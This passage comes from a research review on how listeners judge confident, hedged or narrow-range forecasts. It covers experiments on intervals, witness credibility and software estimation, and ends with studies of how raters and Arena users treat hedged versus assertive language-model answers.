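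Half of the participants in a typical study saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. The other half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Both groups saw the same best guess, so any difference in how often they followed it must have come from the interval.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and in seven the difference was statistically significant. The exception was a baseball study in which participants chose the model's forecast 49.6% of the time with an interval and 50.6% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effects were small. In the largest sports study, with 3,842 participants, the interval raised the share of forecasts that people adopted from 30.4% to 33.1%. In the survey study, it raised the share from 34.8% to about 41%.

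The result held when participants first saw how the adviser's earlier forecasts had turned out. In three baseball studies, they saw the forecasts for 15 past games next to the number of hits in each. An interval evidently makes even bad advice more credible. In one study, a human adviser's predictions were random numbers, and people still followed them more often when they came with an interval (35.4% versus 31.1% without one).

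In one study, some participants read that an adviser's best guess was 56 out of 100, with a 75% chance that the answer was between 50 and 62. Others read the same best guess, with a 95% chance that the answer was between 46 and 66. The first group adopted the advice 40.6% of the time and the second group 40.8%, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about three percentage points in either direction. Participants rated the advice with the wider interval as slightly more accurate, though this difference could be due to chance.

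This is good evidence that people don't penalize a moderately wide range. It is weaker evidence about overconfidence, because the two intervals expressed the same belief. The 95% interval was 20 points wide and the 75% interval was 12 points wide, a ratio of about 1.7, as expected for a normal distribution. A participant who understood the percentages had no reason to prefer either. To test whether people reward overconfidence, an experimenter would have to show them a 95% interval only 12 points wide.

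Participants also used the intervals to check their own predictions. In the survey study, those whose prediction fell outside the 95% interval adopted the advice 46.3% of the time, compared with 36.3% for similar people who saw no interval. Those whose prediction fell inside it adopted the advice 28.2% of the time, compared with 31.7% for similar people who saw no interval, so the interval may have encouraged them to keep their own answer. In the COVID-19 study, people whose prediction fell inside the interval gave the advice significantly less weight when they could see the interval.

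This may explain why the two widths did equally well. The 75% interval excluded more people (about 81%, against 69% for the 95% interval), but the 95% interval had a larger effect on the people it excluded (10 percentage points, against 8). The overall gain is about 6 points for both. This explanation is tentative because Gaertig and Simmons ran the analysis after the fact, and the people inside an interval differ from those outside it in other ways.

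Researchers have found similar results in other fields. Gaertig and Simmons cite Joslyn and LeClerc (2016), who found that people trusted climate projections more when they came with a 90% interval, and van der Bles and colleagues (2020), who found no loss of trust in a scientific source that gave a numerical range. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that medicine may be different because patients may tolerate less uncertainty and want a clear recommendation.

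### How a range looks after the event

People judge a range differently when they are asked whether it was correct. Teigen and colleagues tested this in five experiments with forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions. In the first, 250 Americans read two geologists' predictions of how far lava would flow from a volcano. Geologist A predicted 25 to 35 kilometres and geologist B predicted 5 to 55, so the ranges had the same midpoint. Before they learned the outcome, 88% of participants thought that A conveyed more certainty and 87% thought that A used more advanced prediction models.

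Participants then learned how far the lava had flowed and rated each forecast from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). When the flow reached 45 kilometres, outside A's range but inside B's, A's forecast averaged 3.24 and B's 5.31. When it reached 55 kilometres, B's upper bound, B's rating was about the same, at 5.47. At 65 kilometres both geologists were wrong, and B's rating fell to 4.11, still well above A's 2.31.

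Teigen and colleagues use the term "boundary effect" for people's tendency to treat the ends of a range as a line between right and wrong. People pay little attention to where an outcome falls within the range, but they rate large misses more harshly than small ones.

The effect can outweigh a closer best guess. In the third experiment, 170 Norwegian students each judged only one forecast per event. One flood forecast gave a range of 2 to 8 kilometres, with 5 most likely, and another gave 5 to 7 kilometres, with 6 most likely. The flood reached 8 kilometres. Students rated the first forecast, whose range included the outcome, as more correct, although the second had the closer best guess. Ratings for a similar pair of volcano forecasts followed the same pattern. Average ratings were between 3.1 and 3.7 for the narrow forecasts and between 4.6 and 5.1 for the wide ones. The gap was larger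 among students who were better with numbers.

These ratings seem to contradict the UN item, in which most people preferred a narrow range even though it missed the true number. Teigen and colleagues point out that Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate people preferred, while participants in the geology experiments rated how correct each forecast was. The relative difference in width was also larger in the UN item, where the wide range was 25 times as wide as the narrow one. Geologist B's range was only five times as wide as A's. With λ at 0.49, the trade-off model gives a better score to the narrow range for the UN item and to the wide range for a lava flow of 45 kilometres, so the same person could hold both opinions.

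In the fourth experiment, participants also rated how expert each forecaster seemed and how much they would trust that person's future forecasts. One hydrologist had predicted that a lake would most likely rise by 40 centimetres, and another that it would most likely rise by 20 to 60. The table gives the average ratings from 180 students, divided into four groups that learned of different outcomes.

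| Actual rise | Correctness: "40 cm" | Correctness: "20 to 60 cm" | Expertise and trust: "40 cm" | Expertise and trust: "20 to 60 cm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 6.49 | 5.66 | 6.18 | 5.18 |
| 50 cm | 4.32 | 5.46 | 5.06 | 4.90 |
| 60 cm | 3.57 | 5.17 | 4.47 | 5.10 |
| 70 cm | 2.93 | 4.20 | 3.65 | 4.25 |

A single outcome was enough to change whom the students trusted. They trusted the hydrologist who gave one number much more when it was exactly right, and steadily less the further the outcome was from it. Their trust in the hydrologist who gave a range hardly changed unless the outcome fell outside the range. At 50 centimetres, students considered the single number clearly less correct than the range but trusted the two hydrologists about equally, so correctness was not all that mattered to them.

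These results give the timing argument some support, because the forecaster who looked better before the outcome often looked worse after it. But participants in the experiments answered different questions at the two times, which may account for some of the reversal. In the first experiment, they judged certainty and sophistication before the eruption and correctness after it. A cleaner test would be to ask people which geologist they would hire, both before and after the outcome.

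The boundary effect also shows that judging forecasts after the event can create its own bias. If every outcome inside a range counts as a success, forecasters can get higher ratings by widening their ranges. In the second experiment, geologist A predicted a flood of 4 to 7 kilometres with 50% probability, and geologist B predicted one of 2 to 9 kilometres with 90% probability. The two forecasts are compatible, and half of all outcomes should fall outside an honest 50% range. Participants nevertheless gave A an average rating of 3.17 for a miss and B 6.06 for a hit. Forecasters rated this way would learn to avoid 50% ranges.

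Forecasters can also avoid blame by how they word an estimate. In the fifth experiment, students read that experts expected a lake to rise by 20 to 60 centimetres, then completed a hydrologist's statement about how much it "can" rise. Most wrote 60. When the lake then rose by 70 centimetres, they still rated the statement 5.72 out of 7. Saying that the lake "can" rise by 60 centimetres does not rule out a rise of 70, as giving 60 as the maximum would have.

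### What makes a narrow range attractive

Absurdly wide alternatives can explain Yaniv and Foster's 90% majorities but not the software professionals' vote. The wide ranges in the software study were about three times as wide as the narrow ones overall, which is roughly as wide as an honest developer would have needed to make them, and one of the five still missed the actual value.

Giving a best guess with the range does not remove the preference either. Both developers gave the professionals the same best guesses. In the first volcano experiment, Teigen and colleagues told half of the participants that both geologists considered 30 kilometres most likely and did not tell the rest. In the two groups, 87% and 89% thought that the narrow forecast conveyed more certainty.

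The best guess may matter more in Gaertig and Simmons's 2023 studies because it was what the participants, who were sports fans, had to submit. They could use the number 45 and treat "30 to 60" as extra information. A software project manager cannot set the range aside so easily, because a wide one means a larger reserve in the budget or a delivery date that nobody can promise. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that managers like narrow ranges partly because they make planning easier.

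The confidence levels attached to the ranges may matter even more. When two developers both claimed 90% confidence, the one who gave narrow ranges looked more skilled. When geologist A gave a narrow range with 50% confidence and geologist B a wide one with 90%, 58% of participants thought B had the more advanced model and 87% considered B more certain. Nearly the same proportion had considered the narrow forecast more certain when neither geologist gave a percentage. Gaertig and Simmons's 75% and 95% intervals, which also had appropriate confidence labels, were equally persuasive.

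People seem to read a narrow range as a sign of confidence unless a stated confidence level indicates otherwise. If so, accurate labels would keep an honest forecaster from looking less confident than another honest forecaster who gives a narrower range, but they would not help against a rival who labels a 50% range as 90%. This interpretation rests on comparing experiments with different tasks, questions and participants, so it needs a direct test in which the same people see both correctly and wrongly labelled ranges.

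Psychologists call the tendency to take a display of confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. Gaertig and Simmons credit the idea to Price and Stone (2004). They also cite Radzevick and Moore (2011), who found that people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. A confident tone and a narrow range can both serve as the display, which would explain why listeners dislike "I'm not sure" but accept a range from an adviser who states it without apology and so sounds competent.

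The heuristic is sensible as long as speakers choose their precision honestly. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that listeners normally consider fine-grained expressions more precise and rely on them more. They found that this effect disappears when listeners have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. The software professionals had seen the narrow ranges miss in two of five tasks, but most of them still did not doubt the developer's skill.

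## What changes when outcomes come back: experiments and forecasting records

The people who judged the UN estimates and the software developers' ranges knew the true values when they chose, so their choices cannot show how learning an outcome changes an opinion. Other researchers have told some people whether an adviser had been right and left others uninformed, or asked the same people for a judgment before and after they learned of an error. Most of these researchers varied how sure the speaker claimed to be rather than how wide a range was.

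### Witnesses caught in an error

Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes two experiments with courtroom testimony from Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or uncertain, and in half of the versions made an error, placing a thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was. With only about 12 students per version, the size of these effects is uncertain.

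In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. They judged credibility both times, so a change of question cannot explain this reversal, although it might explain the one in Teigen's volcano experiment.

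MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney followed this up in 2008 with two more experiments on opposing witnesses. They concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. The researchers call a speaker calibrated if the speaker is confident when right and unconfident when wrong. A forecaster who says "70%" every time and is right 70% of the time is calibrated over many cases but would not meet this stricter definition.

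Keeping track of a speaker's confidence and accuracy takes mental effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Adults later believed the second witness. Children aged five and six believed the first, and so did adults who had to do another demanding task at the same time.

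### A record that is free, hidden or for sale

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested numerical advice in *Cheap talk and credibility*. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by spreading probability over fourteen ten-pound bands. A fictional adviser then named one band and gave a probability that it was right, and participants could revise their estimates. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

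The confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and the unconfident ones about 30%. Every band was ten pounds wide, so if the advisers' beliefs were normally distributed, an honest 90% interval would be about 8 pounds wide for the confident adviser and 43 pounds wide for the unconfident one. Some advisers named the right band for five photographs in a row, and others were two to four bands off every time.

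In the second of their two studies, Sah and colleagues divided 377 people into three groups. One group learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, another never found out, and the third could buy the information. The table shows how credible the first two groups found their advisers (higher numbers mean more credible).

| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
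|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right every time | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong every time | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing about accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Confidence raised an adviser's ratings when participants could not check the adviser's accuracy, but lowered them when participants had seen the adviser fail. The result for inaccurate advisers was nearly the same in the first study, where all 184 participants received feedback. They rated confident inaccurate advisers 2.23 and unconfident ones 2.84.

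Participants were right to judge the confident failures more harshly. An adviser whose 95% confidence was justified would miss five times in a row about once in three million attempts, while one whose 30% confidence was justified would do so 17% of the time. But participants were much more lenient about underconfidence. An adviser whose 30% confidence was justified would be right five times in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so the accurate, unconfident adviser was clearly underconfident. In the second study, participants marked this adviser down by only 0.14 points, a difference that could be due to chance. So when listeners can see the record, an adviser has good reason to avoid overstating confidence but little reason to avoid understating it.

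The researchers also measured how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the adviser's. A value of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the participant adopted the adviser's estimate.

| Access to the adviser's record | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Hidden | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

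The advantage of confidence grew as the record became harder to see, and was statistically significant only when the record was for sale or hidden. However, a rough calculation from the published statistics puts the difference in this advantage between the free and hidden conditions at 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.13, so chance could still explain it. The same calculation leaves little doubt that feedback changed credibility ratings.

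Participants who could buy feedback did so about 22% of the time. It cost one lottery ticket, and a perfect estimate earned two. That price may explain why they bought so little, but not why 53% of those with an unconfident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Feedback is more useful for exposing false claims of high confidence, because a single miss is strong evidence against a claim of 95% and almost none against a claim of 30%. People who never bought feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.42 towards an unconfident one. Buyers moved equally far towards both, but because they chose to buy, they may have differed from the others from the start.

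These experiments support the main step in Yaniv and Foster's timing argument, that people reward confidence before they can check whether it is justified and stop when they see that it was not. They do not measure the effect of delay, because participants learned the outcome within moments or never, and none had to remember an estimate for a year.

### Why a visible record may not be enough

Of Jørgensen's 37 software professionals, 35 chose the developer with narrow ranges even though they knew the outcomes. That developer had missed two tasks out of five, whereas Sah's inaccurate advisers missed all five. Real forecasters are more like the developer, since even badly overconfident forecasters are often right.

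Price and Stone's 2004 experiment, which Sah and colleagues discuss, shows that people can prefer an overconfident adviser even after seeing mixed results. Two advisers predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. They always chose the same direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but one stated confidence levels 15 percentage points higher than the other's. Participants saw the results and still preferred the more confident adviser.

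A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two advisers make the same 24 predictions and get 18 right, but one says "75%" every time and the other "90%". A common proper scoring rule penalizes each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if not. The 90% adviser gets a smaller penalty on each correct prediction (0.01 against 0.0625) and a larger one on each wrong prediction (0.81 against 0.5625). The penalties total 5.04 for the 90% adviser and 4.50 for the 75% adviser. A listener who counts how often each adviser scored better would choose the overconfident one by 18 to 6, although the calibrated one has the lower total penalty.

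Ranges can mislead a listener in the same way. If a narrow range lies inside a wider one, the narrow range looks better every time it contains the truth. A forecaster whose stated 90% intervals contain the truth 65% of the time would win about two-thirds of such comparisons against a calibrated rival. Faster feedback would not help a listener who judges forecasters this way.

People who notice overconfidence may still correct for it too little. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants discounted the confidence of advisers who overstated it, but by much less than was optimal. Other listeners learn too much from single outcomes. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, evaluators compared reports with what happened and judged how well informed each reporter was. They overreacted to whether a report proved accurate, which rewards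 luck as well as knowledge.

How a speaker expresses confidence also matters. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes conflicting earlier findings. Witnesses lost credibility when their confidence proved unfounded, but Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that overconfident group members kept their status even after others had seen how they performed. Tenney and colleagues suspected that the results depended on whether people stated their confidence in words or showed it through posture or tone of voice.

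In five experiments, participants compared a confident person with a cautious one and then learned how both had performed. At first they preferred the confident person, whether that person had expressed confidence verbally or nonverbally. After seeing the results, they thought less of an overconfident person than of a cautious one if the confidence had been verbal, but still preferred the overconfident person if it had been nonverbal. This preference did not last when the nonverbal confidence was clearly about a claim people could check. A loud voice does not commit a speaker to being 70% or 95% sure, so the speaker can deny having promised anything.

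A listener can check a stated 90% interval against outcomes, at least over many cases. A programmer who says "140 to 150 hours" without giving a confidence level can more easily dismiss it after a miss as only a rough guess. Feedback should therefore do more to correct labelled ranges than unlabelled ones, though none of these experiments compared the two.

### Advisers who compete for an audience

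The timing argument also requires advisers to respond to what listeners reward. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied this with people who tried to sell their advice. In one experiment advisers competed for customers, and in another the researchers paired each adviser with a customer. The advisers were overconfident in both experiments, more so when they competed, and their overconfidence helped them sell.

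Advisers also exaggerate more when they are losing influence. In an experiment in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, 120 participants advised a client on whether a coin was in a black or a white urn. Each adviser saw a grid of black and white squares that showed the probability, so the researchers knew exactly how confident an honest adviser would be. Participants overstated their confidence on average, and did so more when the client was ignoring them than when the client had chosen them. Advisers had equally exact information in both situations, so the extra exaggeration looks like a bid for attention rather than a mistake about the evidence.

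Many of the reporters in Meloso and colleagues' experiment told the truth even when another report would have served their reputation better. A partial penalty therefore probably narrows people's ranges less than the earlier calculations imply.

Software developers seem to feel a similar pressure. One told Jørgensen and colleagues that managers would take very wide ranges as "a total lack of competence". The developer would rather miss more often than give the manager uninformative ranges, which is the trade-off that Yaniv and Foster described.

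### How often people's own ranges contain the truth

Researchers have measured narrow ranges since at least 1969, when Alpert and Raiffa first reported their study of students' estimates. Yaniv and Foster summarize that study and a 1992 one in which Russo and Schoemaker asked business managers about quantities in their own industries. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Connolly and Dean in which students estimated their own small programming tasks. The table compares these results with those for general-knowledge questions and larger software projects.

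| Study | Who gave the ranges | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | Students, uncertain quantities | 98% | 58% |
| Yaniv and Foster | Students, general knowledge | 95% | 43% |
| Russo and Schoemaker | Managers, their own industries | 90% | 38% to 58% |
| Connolly and Dean | Students, small programming tasks | 98% | 60% |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Students, 13 software projects | 90% | 62% |
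| Jørgensen and colleagues | Professionals, 3 software projects | None stated | 21% to 44% |

Alpert and Raiffa's students gave ranges that missed the true answer 42% of the time, when they should have missed it 2% of the time. The managers did no better than students usually do, although they were answering questions about their own field. Yaniv and Foster caution that this does not make the managers' expertise worthless. Someone who halves both their errors and the width of their ranges will have the same coverage but give much more useful estimates.

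Only the three industrial projects had records that let Jørgensen and colleagues check the ranges, and even those records needed some rearranging. The ranges for individual activities had no numerical confidence level, but developers were supposed to set them so wide that the actual effort was very unlikely to fall outside. The actual effort fell outside the range for about two-thirds of the 49 activities.

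Optimism alone does not explain these misses, because the actual effort was often below the estimated minimum and the total estimates for the three projects were off by only 6% to 15%. The developers estimated whole projects fairly well but were much too sure about the parts. In one project, the ranges were on average 0.35 times as wide as the best guess, and they would have needed to be about 3.0 times as wide as the best guess to cover 90% of the activities. For a task expected to take 100 hours, that means a range 300 hours wide instead of 35. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that the project would have accepted such wide ranges.

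The students did better than the professionals mainly because their ranges were about twice as wide, averaging 1.1 times the best guess, compared with 0.5 for the professionals. The students had learned about overconfidence in their course, and nobody expected them to know exactly how long the work would take. The professionals may have felt they had to look competent. But the students also had an explicit 90% target and mostly estimated in teams, so the comparison can't show how much that pressure affected the ranges.

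### Professions with fast and slow feedback

Jørgensen and colleagues name three groups that, according to earlier research, avoid overconfidence: weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races. All three judge many similar events, learn the outcomes immediately, and can systematically compare a record of their predictions with the results. Software estimators usually get incomplete feedback after the project ends, if they get any. By then they may have forgotten their assumptions, and they can blame a miss on a change in the project. People who never wrote down an estimate can convince themselves that they had expected the result all along.

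This contrast fits the timing argument, but the professions differ in many other ways. The number of cases may matter as much as the speed of feedback. A forecaster who makes one prediction a day has 25 outcomes in less than a month, which is enough to expose a large gap in coverage. A manager who finishes four projects a year needs more than six years to collect as many, even if each result arrives immediately.

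The tasks also differ. Tomorrow's weather resembles many earlier days, while a new software project may involve a technology that nobody on the team has used. Bettors and bridge players estimate the probability of a defined event, such as a horse winning or a contract succeeding, rather than a range. The professionals Jørgensen studied were better calibrated when they were given a fixed range and estimated its probability, so some of the difference between professions may come from the form of the question.

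Selection may contribute too. People who misjudge the odds at the racetrack lose money and may stop betting, and studies of expert bridge players leave out people who never became good. Incentives also differ. A bettor bears the full loss from a bad judgment the same day, whereas a developer who gives a narrow range may win a manager's approval. Because feedback and incentives change together in this comparison, it can't show which of them improves calibration.

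Lawyers are a useful test of experience without fast feedback because a case can take years to resolve. *Insightful or wishful* (2010) reports that lawyers were overconfident about achieving their goals in their own cases, and that those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Asking some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail did not help. Experiencing many outcomes is evidently not enough to make lawyers well calibrated, although they may also be overconfident because they want their side to win.

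### What feedback does not correct

If delay were the main reason for narrow ranges, prompt feedback should widen them, but the results of training are mostly disappointing. Yaniv and Foster, reviewing research up to the mid-1990s, report that attempts to improve the calibration of people's intervals had relatively little success. Alpert and Raiffa's students kept giving narrow ranges even after a warning. Connolly and Dean's students raised their coverage from 60% to about 70% when they received training and paid explicit attention to the bounds, but their target was 98%. In Jørgensen's thirty-task experiment, professionals who gave 90% intervals in the usual way did not become calibrated even with immediate results.

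*Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* draws a similar conclusion from more recent research. Being routinely wrong ought to make people less sure, but their excessive certainty persists. One reason may be that people use an outcome to correct their estimate but not the width of their range. A programmer who estimates 140 to 150 hours for a task that takes 171 may conclude that such tasks take about 170 hours, and next time say "165 to 175". The programmer has to look at many misses together to learn that the ranges are too narrow. The forecasters with good records get this kind of summary, but people in a short experiment usually see one answer at a time.

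People may also pay little attention to the confidence level they are asked for. Jørgensen and colleagues had four groups of students, 105 in all, estimate the same programming task, each group at a different confidence level. The median width was 0.8 times the best guess for 50% intervals and 0.7 times for 75%, 90% and 99% intervals. If the 50% intervals were the right width and the uncertainty was normally distributed, the 99% intervals should have been about 3.1 times the best guess. The researchers expect that a student asked for both a 50% and a 99% range would make the 99% range wider. But someone who gives the same range for either request needs to learn what the percentage means before feedback on coverage can help much.

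Jørgensen and colleagues recommend regular practice on estimation tasks, with written assumptions and a thorough review afterwards. Organisations can also use their records to write a rule for setting ranges. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory suggested a range from half to double the estimate once the requirements were complete, so an estimate of 150 hours would become "75 to 300 hours". After detailed design, the range narrowed to within a factor of 1.25. Such a rule would have raised coverage in the industrial projects, and developers would not have had to volunteer a wide range themselves.

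Late feedback can explain why a confident adviser keeps an audience after being wrong, and why software estimators can keep believing in their ranges. It doesn't explain as well why students give narrow ranges for general-knowledge questions in an experiment, where they have no client to impress and no reputation to protect. They may be following a habit from conversation, or they may not realize how little they know.

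People can favor informative answers even when they have a financial reason to be cautious. Yaniv and Foster cite a 1993 study in which Bar-Hillel and Neter described a person and asked participants to predict which group the person belonged to. Participants often chose a narrow category, such as the physics department, over the natural sciences, although everyone in the physics department is also in the natural sciences. They did so even in a version where the broader answer had the higher expected payoff.

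## Human ratings of confident and hedged AI answers

Most of the advisers in the experiments so far were human, and people may reward different things when they rate answers from language models. Nearly all the research on these ratings is about wording, such as "perhaps" or "definitely", rather than numerical ranges.

### Hedges and emphatic phrases in rating data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted hedges and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm sure", in four public datasets used to train an openly available reward model. The datasets pair an answer or summary that a rater chose with one the rater rejected. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

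| Kind of phrase | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often raters chose a text with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| Emphatic phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

Raters slightly preferred plain statements to texts that hedged or used an emphatic phrase to show certainty. Emphatic texts did almost as badly as hedged ones. When Zhou and colleagues compared the types directly, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The comparison with emphatic texts must rest on few cases, because if the phrases occur independently, only about three pairs in a thousand set a hedged text against an emphatic one.

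These counts don't show that raters rejected answers because they were hedged. Models may hedge more often in poor answers, which raters may reject for their quality. One of the datasets is called Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, which suggests that its labels may not all reflect human choices.

More recent evidence comes from Arena, a website where users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different traits of an answer predicted these votes, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 10,000 conversations from the summer of 2024. An AI model marked which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. Making more confident statements scored +0.10, and admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05.

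Both effects are small. If the two answers differed in confidence in every pair, a score of +0.10 means that users voted for the more confident one 55% of the time. If they differed in only half of the pairs, users chose the more confident one in 60% of those. Factual correctness scored +0.11, about the same as confidence, so users may have voted for confident answers because those answers were more often right.

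In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used a statistical model of 115,396 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how each feature of style affected an answer's chance of winning, with accuracy, length and formatting held fixed. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. They estimated that an answer with tentative hedging would win about 47.5% of the time against an otherwise identical answer without it. An answer with what they call assertive hedging would win about 48.8% of the time.

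These results are close to the 47.1% and 48.0% from the older datasets, although the definitions of the phrases may differ. They suggest that the apparent preference for confident answers in the *Feedback Forensics* results arises largely because those answers are better in other ways. The two Arena analyses are not fully independent, because both use votes from the summer of 2024.

Accuracy mattered far more than hedging. The average user chose an answer with an accuracy score of 7 over one with a score of 3 about 73% of the time. Users evidently notice many errors without waiting for an outcome, though the researchers did not analyse forecasts separately.

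Users also disagreed about hedging. If their tastes follow the normal distribution that Fradkin and colleagues assume, about 37% of users slightly prefer tentative answers, although the estimate of how widely tastes vary is imprecise. The researchers also can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste between questions.

Preference training could magnify the small average penalty, as in the earlier example with β at 0.1. Suppose the starting model hedges in half its answers and the reward model learns exactly the penalty that Fradkin and colleagues estimated, a score difference of 0.10. The trained model would then hedge in about 27% of its answers.

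But training magnifies every other preference too. When one answer was longer by one standard deviation, Arena users chose it about 60% of the time. The same calculation turns this into odds of about 49 to 1 in favour of the longer answer. If longer answers contain more hedges, the preference for length could outweigh the penalty for hedging. A reward model may also exaggerate the penalty, as the one Zhou and colleagues tested seems to have done.

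### Errors that crowdworkers miss in assertive answers

A confident tone can also raise an answer's rating by making raters less likely to notice its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this with five language models, which summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. For some answers, the model was given a hidden instruction either to respond authoritatively and persuasively or to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". For the others, it was given no instruction about tone.

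One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third judged how assertive the answers were. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows how many answers each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
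|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone of the answers became more assertive, crowdworkers marked fewer errors and the researchers marked more. Crowdworkers marked errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers, 21% for answers written with no tone instruction, and 9% for authoritative answers. They also missed more cases in which an authoritative answer misrepresented the text it was supposed to summarize or describe.

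If the errors the researchers marked represent the full penalty, these percentages are very rough estimates of δ, the share of the penalty that reaches the forecaster. An assertive tone would then reduce δ even for facts that a rater could check. The analogy is loose, because the crowdworkers may have marked different errors from the ones the researchers found, and a factual error in a product description is not the same as an interval that misses the true value.

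The crowdworkers could have looked up the facts, and were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that allowed less than three minutes. Raters who work this fast have to judge largely by impression, so a settled fact can be as unknown to them as a future event.

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although changing the question doesn't change whether an answer's facts are true. A bad general impression evidently made them more suspicious of the facts, and a good one may have made them less suspicious.

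The cautious instruction raised the share of answers in which the model refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. Raters could reasonably mark such an answer down for being unhelpful, whatever they thought of its tone.

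The researchers left refusals out of their main comparison and report that including them doesn't change the conclusions much. Even so, the cautious answers came from requests the model didn't refuse. They also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. This probably explains why the researchers found fewer errors in them. The difference could also be due to chance because, judging by the percentages, they checked only about 50 to 60 answers for each instruction.

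The same problem affects the overall quality ratings. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, and cautious answers got the lowest ratings. But Hosking and colleagues also found that refusing a request lowered quality ratings more than any other kind of error, while factual errors lowered them much less. So we can't tell from the correlation how much raters would penalize an answer that was equally complete but hedged. The evidence that raters miss errors is stronger because it comes from comparing two groups' judgments of answers with the same tone.

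### Relying on an answer or looking it up

Ratings and reliance can differ because a rater only says which answer is better, while a user has to decide whether to act on one. Zhou and colleagues measured reliance by showing 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent named Marvin, such as "I think it's...". Participants decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later, without seeing the city Marvin named.

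People relied on nearly 90% of replies that began with an emphatic phrase, nearly 90% of plain replies such as "The answer is...", and only about 10% of replies that began with a hedge. People apparently take the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty. If this extends to ranges, a plain "140 to 150 hours" would sound confident too.

Hedges had a far larger effect here than in the rating data, where they changed the outcome by only two or three percentage points. One reason must be that participants had only the hedge to judge by, whereas a rater sees the whole answer. Participants could also look up the answer without penalty. A hedge can therefore make people much more likely to check an answer while barely lowering its rating.

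Zhou and colleagues then turned the task into a game with 50 rounds and immediate feedback. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for looking up the answer themselves. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. In the calibrated condition, Marvin was emphatic when right and hedged when wrong. Participants soon learned to follow these signals and made the right decision 97% of the time.

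In the overconfident condition, Marvin gave five wrong answers emphatically during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the remaining 30. In the underconfident condition, Marvin hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Each condition had 25 new participants. The table shows how often they made the right decision.

| Marvin's early errors | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
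| Five wrong answers given emphatically | 76% | 86% |
| Five correct answers given with a hedge | 66% | 98% |

The low early scores result mostly from the study's design. Someone who relied on every emphatic answer and looked up every hedged one would have been right in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75%, in either condition. The results after Marvin became calibrated are more informative. Participants who had used an overconfident Marvin still made the wrong decision 14% of the time, while those who had used an underconfident Marvin recovered completely.

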